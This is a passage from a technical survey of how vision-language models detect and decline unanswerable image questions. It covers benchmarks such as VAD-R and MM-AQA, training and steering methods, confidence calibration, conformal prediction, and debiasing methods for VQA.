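He and Chen built VAD-R from unedited photographs to avoid these clues, and released it in September 2026. A Qwen model wrote candidate questions, and the researchers kept roughly the third whose answerability was hardest to predict from the wording. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked the unanswerable candidates against the photographs and accepted 926 of 4,066. The researchers added 926 answerable questions and set aside 300 questions for testing, half of them unanswerable. A person who checked 100 test questions found 93 labels correct, 6 wrong and 1 borderline.

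Most of the unanswerable questions are about things too small to make out (52%) or hidden from view (44%), and some are both. Only 9.5% are about something absent. VAD-R therefore mainly tests cases like the milk carton, where the date exists but faces the wall, and complements the tests of absent objects in the previous section.

Each model received every question in two modes. In direct mode, it got only the image and the question. In judgement mode, it also got the instruction "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and had to reply yes or no.

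| Model | Unanswerable questions declined in direct mode | Judged unanswerable when asked | Answerable questions wrongly judged unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Average of eight open-weight models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
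| Average of three commercial models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Every model declined far more often when asked to judge whether a question was answerable. GPT-5.4-mini answered 88% of the unanswerable questions in direct mode but judged 89% of them unanswerable in judgement mode.

The 94.9% figure overstates how well the commercial models recognise missing evidence because, as the last column shows, Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close to replying "no" to everything. Across both kinds of question, the commercial models judged correctly 81.7% of the time and the open-weight models 77.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models can therefore often tell the two kinds apart, but they make many mistakes.

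Counting questions had the widest gap. GPT-5.4-mini declined 1.6% of the unanswerable ones in direct mode but labeled all of them unanswerable when asked. Every model declined fewer than 13% in direct mode. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it sent questions without an image. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting. Perhaps "how many" prompts a number so strongly that models rarely decline, although neither study tested this.

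With 150 unanswerable test questions, each model's rate has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B was used to help choose those questions, so its score of 96.7% in judgement mode is probably too high. The three commercial models are their developers' smaller, cheaper ones. He and Chen didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the gap may be smaller in those models.

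### Information the model has but doesn't use

He and Chen also looked for signs of answerability inside two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each layer, they recorded the hidden state of the last token before the reply. They averaged these states over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones, and drew a line between the two averages. A new question then gets a score for its position along that line:

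*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / *σ*

Here *h* is the new question's hidden state, *c* is the midpoint between the two averages, *d* is a unit vector pointing towards the answerable average, and *σ* is the typical spread of the training questions along the line. A positive score means the question is on the answerable side.

In the later layers, the scores separated the two groups well. The researchers drew the line from judgement mode and used it to score hidden states from direct mode. In the 3B model, a random answerable question scored higher than a random unanswerable one 90.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 92.0% for hidden states from judgement mode itself. So the hidden states contained nearly as much information about whether the question was answerable when the model was about to answer without having been asked whether it could.

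The text and image checks make this result more convincing, since neither the text nor the image alone predicted answerability. The result shows that a researcher with labelled examples can extract the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. It also conflicts with Kim, Song and Lim's study, in which probes of the older InstructBLIP did little better than chance. The newer models or the different questions may explain the disagreement. *TRAPSBench* (2026) supports He and Chen's view, reporting that on physics questions about videos, models encode restraint but fail to express it.

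He and Chen attribute the gap to a bias towards answering, which instruction tuning and preference training can create. They didn't test this by changing how the models were originally trained.

### Training an explicit decision

Their remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model first commit to a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes its reasoning, and finally either an answer or an explanation of what is missing.

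Training has several parts besides the usual practice on example replies. A small classifier learns to predict A or U from the later hidden states. The model's own scores for the two tokens, *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>U</sub>, are trained with a margin loss:

loss = max(0, *γ* − *s* × (*v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>U</sub>))

Here *s* is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and *γ* is the required margin, set to 1. If an unanswerable question gets scores of 2.0 for A and 2.5 for U, U leads by only 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 and training widens the lead. Another loss makes the rest of the reply less likely after the wrong token, which discourages the model from choosing U and then answering anyway.

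For each question, the finished system takes a weighted average of the classifier's probability of A and the probability from the model's own token scores, with weights chosen on separate questions. If the result is below 50%, the system inserts U and the model explains what is missing.

Rep2Act raised the share of correct answer-or-decline decisions on VAD-R from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B model. With Rep2Act, the 3B model declined 86.0% of unanswerable questions and attempted 86.7% of answerable ones, so it wrongly declined about one in eight of those. Ordinary fine-tuning on similar replies reached at most 77.7%. Scores on three general VQA tests changed by less than one point.

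The explicit decision seems to matter more than strengthening the internal signal. He and Chen also tried training the hidden states in direct mode to score as they did in judgement mode. This raised the share of correct decisions by less than one percentage point compared with similar training without it.

A system can correctly decline a question but give the wrong reason. Another method they tested used a classifier to detect unanswerable questions, then began the reply with a fixed apology and had the model complete the explanation. It made the right decision 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had both the right decision and the right content. The reason affects what a robot should do next, because moving closer helps only if the object is there.

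Rep2Act's gains mostly disappeared on other tests. The 3B model's decisions were right 56.8% of the time on TUBench, up from 53.3%, and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, up from 50.6%. Declining every question would have scored 53.8% on UNK-VQA. With TUBench's own prompts, Rep2Act raised the 3B model's combined score for detecting unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 53.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%. But a developer shouldn't expect training on one kind of missing evidence to cover the others.

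### Cheaper methods and wrongly refused questions

The easiest method is to use the judgement prompt as a separate step. The software first asks the model whether the image has enough information to answer the question, and sends the question itself only after a "yes". This needs no access to the model's internals, but it adds a request for every question. VAD-R shows that the rate of wrong refusals varies greatly between models.

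A standing instruction to decline avoids the extra request, but its effect is less predictable. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "unanswerable" if the image lacked the information a question needed. They tested this on UNK-VQA's multiple-choice questions, which included an "Unanswerable" option. The instruction raised the share of unanswerable questions that LLaVA-1.6 declined from 33.2% to 93.8%, but reduced its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. It barely affected Qwen3.5-2B.

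The position of an instruction can affect how often a model refuses to answer. In October, Suresh and colleagues moved their instruction about missing evidence from before the question to after it. Refusals of MoHoBench questions fell by about 8 points in two InternVL3 models but rose by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Anyone who changes the model behind a product should therefore retest the instruction.

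Feature steering changes the model's hidden states while it reads the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They found some features that were more active when the model correctly declined and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They strengthened three of the declining features and weakened three of the answering features, making a larger change when the declining features were already active.

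On UNK-VQA, steering gave LLaVA-1.6 a modestly better balance between declining and answering than the instruction did. With steering, the model declined 50.3% of unanswerable questions and answered 31.5% of answerable ones correctly. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. A simpler kind of steering without the autoencoder reached 38.2%.

On MM-UPD, the instruction did better than steering, averaging 46.8% against 44.4%, and using both gave 49.2%. Hasanov and colleagues counted a success only when the model both answered a question and declined its unanswerable version. Steering was weakest when the correct option was missing, perhaps because the question still matches the image.

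Suresh and colleagues tried a simpler form of steering on MoHoBench. They added the average difference between the hidden states of refused and answered questions, which raised refusals by 1 to 15 points depending on the model and prompt. Adding a random direction had no clear effect.

Suresh and colleagues tested four methods of post-training, which is further training on example replies or preferences. Two of the methods raised refusals to 84–95% without any added instruction, but up to a third of one model's replies combined a refusal with an attempted answer. When Zhu and colleagues applied one of these methods to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on MoHoBench rose from 28.9% to 97.5%, but the average quality score for the model's stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.7 out of 10.

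The table compares these methods. They come from different tests, so the rows don't give a ranking.

| Method | Model and test | Unanswerable questions declined | Effect on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate judgement | GPT-5.4-mini, VAD-R | 11.9% → 89.4% | 9.9% of answerable questions wrongly refused |
| Instruction | LLaVA-1.6, UNK-VQA | 33.2% → 93.8% | Correct answers 37.5% → 6.1% |
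| Instruction | Qwen3.5-2B, UNK-VQA | 12.6% → 16.4% | Correct answers 43.4% → 43.0% |
| Feature steering | LLaVA-1.6, UNK-VQA | 33.2% → 50.3% | Correct answers 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Feature steering | Qwen3.5-2B, UNK-VQA | 12.6% → 50.9% | Correct answers 43.4% → 32.4% |
| Post-training on example replies | InternVL3-8B, MoHoBench | 26.6% → 90.3% | No refusals of 176 requests to describe an image |
| Rep2Act | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VAD-R | 13.3% → 86.0% | 13.3% of answerable questions wrongly refused |

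The method in the post-training row appears to have no downside mainly because its check was easy. Any image can be described, so a model could pass while still refusing to say whether a clearly visible stove is off. Scores on a general college-level test didn't change detectably either, but that test doesn't measure refusals of everyday questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) used a harder check, with spatial questions about objects that might be hidden. No model both declined more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right to decline in more than 55% of its refusals.

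How much wrong refusals matter also depends on how common unanswerable questions are, and VAD-R's even split between answerable and unanswerable questions is probably unlike what most homes would see. If a household asked 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable, a system with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates in judgement mode would correctly decline about 18 and wrongly refuse 8. If only 5 of the 100 were unanswerable, it would correctly decline between 4 and 5 and wrongly refuse 9, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. People who get that many needless refusals may start to ignore them or switch the check off.

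## Measuring confidence and setting a threshold for answering

A check that only accepts or refuses each question applies the same standard to reading a medicine label as to naming the colour of a sock. With a confidence score, a developer can have the system answer only when the score is above a threshold, and can set the threshold higher where mistakes do more harm. This works only if answers with higher scores are right more often, which depends on where the scores come from.

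### Where the score comes from

The easiest score to compute is the probability of the answer. For a classifier, this is the highest softmax probability. For a vision-language model, it can be the average probability of the tokens in the answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.83. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, but anyone can prompt a model for a numerical confidence rating.

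Developers can also measure confidence by agreement, asking the same question ten times with some randomness in the replies and counting how many match. A model that relies on the question rather than the image may well answer "yellow" about a green banana all ten times, so agreement is a poor way to detect errors caused by language priors. It also takes much more compute than a single answer. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that needs one answer and one short extra request, and that beat ten-sample agreement for all four models tested on MMMU-Pro.

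A developer can also train a separate network, called a selector, to predict whether an answer is right. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues built one that receives a VQA system's internal representations of the question, image and answer. They trained it on about 86,000 questions that were not in the VQA system's training data.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) points out that a confidence score, like the system it checks, can rely on the question without regard to the image, by learning which kinds of question a model usually gets right. Whitehead and colleagues tested a selector that received only the question. When they allowed 20% of answers to be wrong, it let the system answer 76% of questions, compared with 82% for the full selector. When they allowed only 1% to be wrong, it let the system answer 0.02% of questions, compared with 12.92% for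 the full selector.

### Checking the score against the answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from actual accuracy. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *n*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|, summed over bins *b*

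Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of answers in a bin and *n* is the total number of answers. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer and gets 90 of 100 right, its ECE is zero, but the confidence scores don't help find the ten wrong answers.

AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

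A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked the small open-weight model Qwen2-VL-2B to identify food in photographs, some of them degraded. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. With heavy motion blur, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and average token probability had 0.96. With heavy glare, the figures were 0.69 and 0.91. Ferdous emphasises the result on clean photographs (0.49 against 0.92), but the model got 99 of those 100 right, so that comparison depends on a single wrong answer.

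Newer models vary in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), a text-only test, found that newer models are not always better calibrated and that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested AI agents on answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. With visual material, *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had low accuracy with both text and video answer options and was about equally overconfident on each.

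Training can lower calibration error. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean. Confidences of 0.3 for what it saw and 0.9 for its reasoning combine to 0.45, so low confidence in either one keeps the overall score low. When *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this method on two Qwen3-VL models, calibration error fell, but the stated confidence did not become more closely tied to the model's own account of the image and its reasoning. The tie to its account of the image was the weakest.

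### How many questions a system can answer safely

Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). Whitehead and colleagues measured this trade-off on VQA v2. Their most accurate system, a classifier called CLIP-ViL, answered about 70% of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. The table shows its maximum coverage at four levels of risk.

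| Source of the score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest output probability | 6.83% | 34.08% | 54.00% | 82.30% |
| Recalibrated probability | 12.43% | 36.02% | 54.03% | 82.54% |
| Trained selector | 15.66% | 37.92% | 55.81% | 82.74% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong | 65.71% | 71.86% | 77.79% | 87.51% |

At 1% risk, the selector more than doubled coverage, but the system still declined about 84% of the questions. (Whitehead and colleagues first reported the selector's coverage as 16.3%, then corrected it because their scoring had used slightly different reference answers.) The selector's advantage almost disappears at 20% risk, so it is most useful where mistakes are serious.

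A selector helps partly because it can learn to recognise when a classifier has split its probability among synonyms, such as "sunny" and "clear" for the same weather. The recalibration in the table also helps because it adjusts each possible answer separately, which can change how questions rank. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides all the scores by one number, leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't improve the trade-off.

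### When an answer is worth giving

An acceptable level of risk is hard to choose in the abstract, and it may be easier to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with how useful a right one is. Whitehead and colleagues' effective reliability score uses this comparison. A right answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how many human annotators gave it. A completely wrong answer loses *c* points, and an abstention earns 0. The score is the average over all questions.

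Suppose an answer is either fully right, with probability *p*, or completely wrong. Answering then earns, on average:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when *p* − *c* + *pc* > 0. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, so the rule is to answer only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The table gives this threshold for three costs, along with CLIP-ViL's scores per 100 questions.

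| Cost of a wrong answer, *c* | Answer only if *p* exceeds | Score when answering everything | Score with selector | Coverage with selector | Risk with selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 79.1% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 0.91 | −153.3 | 25.9 | 39.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.99 | −2,162.8 | 8.0 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

Whitehead and colleagues chose whichever threshold performed best on a separate set of questions, rather than calculating it with the formula. This method works even when a confidence score isn't a true probability.

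*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score. Under this score, a system does better than one that never answers only if its risk is below 1/(1 + *c*), which is 50%, 9.1% or 1.0% when *c* is 1, 10 or 100. A system that is wrong in 5% of its answers therefore does better than one that never answers when *c* is 10, but worse when *c* is 100.

The rule also gives no penalty for abstaining, but a blind person who gets no answer may have to find someone else to ask. If abstaining carries a penalty of *a* points, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 10 and *a* at 1, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.91.

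### How overconfidence defeats the rule

The *p* in the rule is the real probability that the answer is right, which may be far from the model's own estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence would pass the threshold of 0.91 that applies when a wrong answer loses 10 points. But if the model is right only 82% of the time, each answer scores 0.82 − 0.18 × 10, or −0.98 points on average, so the system would do better to decline every question.

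Qwen2-VL-2B is a more extreme case. Its stated confidence averaged 0.87 on very dark photographs, where it was right 22% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, it would answer under the rule and lose an average of 0.56 points per question on these photographs. With a penalty of 10, its usual stated confidence of 0.90 falls just short of the threshold, so it would decline nearly every question, including those about clean photographs, on which it was right 99% of the time. When a model gives almost the same confidence every time, a threshold can only accept nearly all its answers or reject nearly all of them.

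Language priors cause a similar problem. The system that was 80% confident about the colour of a missing plate would pass the threshold for a penalty of 1, although its answer had no chance of being right.

### MM-AQA

In April 2026, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste introduced MM-AQA in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. It has 2,079 items, of which 553 come from MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and 1,526 are about long documents. They made nearly half the items unanswerable, for example by masking the image, rewriting the question to mention something absent or adding a caption that contradicts the document.

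The two main measures are abstention recall and accuracy on answerable items, where an abstention counts as a failure. The table shows both for the MMMU part.

| System | Answerable items correct | Unanswerable items declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about the harm of wrong answers | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to assess the evidence first | 64.3% | 62.8% |
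| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, warned about the harm of wrong answers | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 with a verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% |

The verifier is a second agent that receives the question, the evidence and the proposed answer, then either approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". Its instructions state that a wrong approval is worse than an abstention, which may help explain why it rejects so many answers.

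Madhusudhan and colleagues also combine the results into one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*RD* − *WM*) / √((*R* + *W*)(*R* + *M*)(*D* + *W*)(*D* + *M*))

*R* is the number of right answers, and *W* is the number of wrong ones, including every answer to an unanswerable item. *D* is the number of unanswerable items declined, and *M* is the number of answerable items declined. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is about what chance would give. With the standard prompt, Claude's rates correspond to about 182 right answers, 368 wrong ones, 3 unanswerable items declined and no answerable ones declined, which gives an MCC of 0.05.

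With the verifier, the figures become roughly 115, 79, 210 and 150, and the MCC rises to about 0.17. The drop in accuracy from 61% to 38% overstates the loss, because Claude would probably have got many of the 150 declined answerable items wrong. Right answers fell by about 67, while wrong answers to answerable items fell by about 82. About 41% of the remaining answers were still wrong. By the rule above, this system is better than never answering only if the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the benefit of a right one.

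Telling Claude to assess the evidence first did better than the verifier on this part, with an MCC of 0.33 and no loss of accuracy. On the document part, the same instruction cut accuracy from 67.3% to 46.4%. The warning about harm cut it only to 64.6%, and Claude still declined 71.2% of unanswerable items. A developer would need to test both prompts on the kind of question the system is meant to answer.

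Simple confidence scores were also inconsistent. When Claude rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the best rule for the MMMU part was to abstain only at 1, which caught 5.5% of unanswerable items. The best rule for documents was to abstain at 4 or below, which caught 76.6%. The document rule would have cut accuracy on the MMMU part to 47.7%. Agreement among ten answers did worse than chance on the MMMU part, with an MCC of −0.11.

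The researchers filtered the items with models from the same families as the ones they tested, which could have affected the results, although human checkers confirmed 98% of a sample of the unanswerable items. The tested models are also older than the strongest models of December 2026.

### When the images change

A threshold chosen on one set of images works well on similar images. When Whitehead and colleagues applied thresholds chosen on one part of VQA v2 to another part, the risk was within 0.26 percentage points of the target.

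Darkness had a much larger effect in Ferdous's experiment. As the photographs went from clean to very dark, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 points, but its average token probability fell by only about 6 points and its stated confidence by 3. Token probability had separated right answers from wrong ones well under blur and glare, but its AUROC was only 0.62 in the dark. Rescaling the confidence to fit clean photographs lowered the calibration error in most conditions but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in the darkest one. A robot could therefore pass every test its developer ran by day and still be badly wrong at night.

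The evidence on missing video frames is less clear. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions. A confidence threshold of 0.71 cut the model's risk from 23.6% to 9.4% while still letting it answer 63.7% of the questions. Ortiz then reduced the frames from as many as 18 to 6. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model's confidence doesn't reflect the loss of information. But at the same threshold, coverage fell to 53.7% and the risk was 9.3%, so the threshold still limited the risk. Without a threshold, the error rate rose by only about four points, which suggests that the missing frames often didn't matter.

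Before relying on the threshold, a system can use an out-of-distribution detector to estimate whether a new image resembles the ones used for testing, and abstain if it doesn't. The standard baseline uses the model's highest output probability, so it could easily miss dark photographs on which the model remains confident. Ferdous recommends a separate image-quality check before the model runs, and a simple measure of brightness might be enough to catch these photographs.

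Such a detector won't catch most unanswerable questions, though, because an ordinary photograph can fail to show the answer, as when a milk carton's date faces the wall. Checks for answerability can also wrongly reject questions that have answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites a classifier that accepted only 46.27% of a benchmark's ordinary, answerable questions.

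### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee, even when the model's probabilities are poor. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Given a description of the scene and an instruction, a language model proposes four actions. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five.

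Setting the threshold requires a calibration set of examples whose correct options are known. For each example, the developer subtracts the probability the model gave the correct option from 1. In the basic method, with 400 examples and a target of 85%, the developer sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that number is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.08. The kept options will include the correct one at least 85% of the time, on average. Ren and colleagues also adjusted the cutoff so the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

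If only one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks. For example, if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it might keep both options and ask which to use. When the model's probabilities are poor, more options remain, so the robot asks more often.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was to choose a correct plan in 85% of trials. The robot did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. It completed the task in 76% of trials, compared with 51% without help. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not errors in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl.

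The guarantee also assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, that people answer the robot's questions correctly, and that the objects in the scene description are present. False-premise questions break the last assumption. If the robot's vision system mistakes a cat for food, the guarantee covers only the choice among plans for the food.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. A robot could meet an 85% target overall while failing most of the time with one rare object. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) examined image classifiers on changed images and labels and warned against treating average coverage as a guarantee for rare classes.

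*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method directly to claims about images, such as "there is a kettle". It scores each claim by how much the model's probability for it falls when a black image replaces the photograph, so a claim that comes only from a language prior should score near zero. The method then sets the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted claims below a target. In the main test, where half the claims were false, keeping that rate below 5% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, meant withholding more than 80% of all claims.

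Xu and colleagues then let the system zoom in on parts of the photograph before deciding whether to accept a claim. Zooming in can reveal a small kettle, but the system keeps the highest score from any view, so extra views can raise a claim's score but never lower it, even if the claim is false. As a result, the guarantee failed in almost every trial that kept the old threshold. Recalibrating the threshold with the zoomed views included restored the guarantee, and when the system zoomed in only on borderline claims, the share of claims it could accept with errors guaranteed below 10% rose from 23% to 32%.

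## Training and decoding methods that make the image count

A confidence threshold can stop a system from calling a green banana yellow, but the user still doesn't learn the colour. Other methods aim for the right answer by making the system rely more on the image. They change how the network trains, how it picks each word or what the prompt contains. Several of the reported gains had little to do with the image.

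### Training alongside a question-only network

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) added a temporary branch to a VQA classifier. The main network receives the image and the question and scores every answer. The branch receives only the question and gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. During training, the system multiplies each answer's score by the branch's number for that answer and computes the loss from the results.

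For "What color is the banana?", the branch learns to give "yellow" a high number because most bananas in the training data are yellow. If the photograph shows a yellow banana, the multiplication raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the example changes the network only slightly. If the banana is green, the multiplication lowers the probability of "green" and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the example changes the network more. After training, the developer removes the branch and the main network answers alone.

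RUBi raised the score of Cadene and colleagues' own network from 38.46% to 47.11% on VQA-CP v2, the dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. It lowered the score on the ordinary VQA v2 data by about two points, from 63.10% to 61.16%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no and number questions. Accuracy on other questions, such as those about colours and objects, stayed at 43.2%. RUBi also barely shifted the network's weighting towards the parts of the image that people consider relevant.

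Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a similar idea called the learned mixin. They first trained a simple model that receives only the type of question, such as "What color is". They then trained the main network on the combined prediction:

combined probability of *a* ∝ *p*(*a*) × *b*(*a*)<sup>*g*</sup>

Here *p* is the main network's probability for an answer, *b* is the simple model's, and *g* sets how much weight the simple model gets. In the invented plate example, 80% of plates are white and 20% are blue, so the simple model gives 0.8 and 0.2. If *g* is 1 and the main network starts at 0.5 for each colour, the combined prediction is also 0.8 and 0.2, with an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible without the image. The main network can therefore reduce the loss only by telling the plates apart, not by learning that plates are usually white.

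The network learns to set *g* for each question. For "Is this a photo or painting?", the simple model guessed "no", its usual answer to questions that begin "Is this a", and the trained network set *g* to zero. But a network could set *g* to zero for every question and learn the usual answers itself, so Clark and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the simple model's guess influential.

Their network scored 39.18% on VQA-CP v2 with ordinary training, 39.93% with *g* fixed at 1, 48.69% with a learned *g*, and 52.05% with the penalty. They acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength using the test set. They also note that the main network learns little from questions the simple model already gets right, which effectively reduces its training data.

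### Telling matched pairs from mismatched ones

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, gave the network an extra task. They paired each training question with a random image from another question and added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + *α* × *P*(original answer | question, wrong image)

The second term is large if the network still answers "yellow" to the banana question when the picture shows a street. With *α* set to 3, the method raised a standard network's score on VQA-CP v2 from 41.53% to 57.59%. With a fifth of the training data, it reached 52.71%.

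Zhang and colleagues later trained on mismatched pairs too, but they lowered the score of every answer, which let the system reject the question. Zhu and colleagues' term lowers only the probability of the original answer. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the other answers become more likely, so lowering "yes" on a yes/no question raises "no".

### Where the gains came from

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that this side effect alone can produce a high score on VQA-CP. They wrote a program that ignores the image and uses only the question's type. It guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare for that type in training, which tend to be common in the test set. If 90% of the training answers were "yes" and the rest "no", it would answer "no" 90% of the time.

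| Method, on VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% |
| RUBi | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% | 47.11% |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 52.01% |
| Question–image matching | 86.53% | 29.87% | 50.03% | 57.59% |
| Random guesses favouring rare answers | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% |

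The random guesses beat RUBi and the learned mixin on yes/no questions, and beat every method here on number questions. So a high score on either type of question is no evidence that a system uses the image. "Other" questions have too many possible answers for such guessing to work, and on these the methods differ from a standard network by only a few points.

Teney and colleagues also tested a penalty on random images that is nearly the same as Zhu and colleagues' term. Suppose that a network ignores images and that 90% of training answers to "Is this person skiing?" are "yes". The penalty then falls on "yes" nine times out of ten, and the network can reduce it by favouring "no", which happens to be the common answer in the test set. If half the training answers were "yes", the penalty would push equally towards both answers.

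Researchers had usually checked for side effects by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, but this hid most of the drop in accuracy. Teney and colleagues instead set aside 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained network on them. With a strong penalty, its score on the VQA-CP test rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, but its score on the set-aside questions fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. Retraining on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of under three points.

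Some of the improvement may be real. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions, a moderate penalty raised the score on VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and testing, from 45.96% to 47.95%. The score on set-aside questions, where the usual answers stay the same, fell slightly more, from 59.14% to 56.89%.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined HINT and SCR, two methods that seemed more directly visual. Both use people's attention maps or written explanations to train a network to depend on the relevant parts of an image. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong parts marked as relevant, and again with parts chosen at random.

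| Parts marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those that people consider relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people consider irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random parts, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random parts, redrawn in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The same network without either method scored 40.1%. All the versions improved by about the same amount, with no statistically significant differences between them, and mostly got the same questions right.

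Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra training stopped the network from fitting the training answers so closely. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. To test this explanation, they dropped the visual hints and trained the network to score every answer zero on 1% of the data. This network reached 48.9%, about the same as the methods that used human annotations.

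*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the experiments did not test visual grounding fairly. The network received only a set of detected objects, which often lacked the visual information needed to answer the training and test questions. Matching objects by position also marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 matched by meaning. Better hints might therefore still help, but the original gains can't be evidence for that, because the random hints worked as well as the human ones.

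### Rewarding current models for using the image

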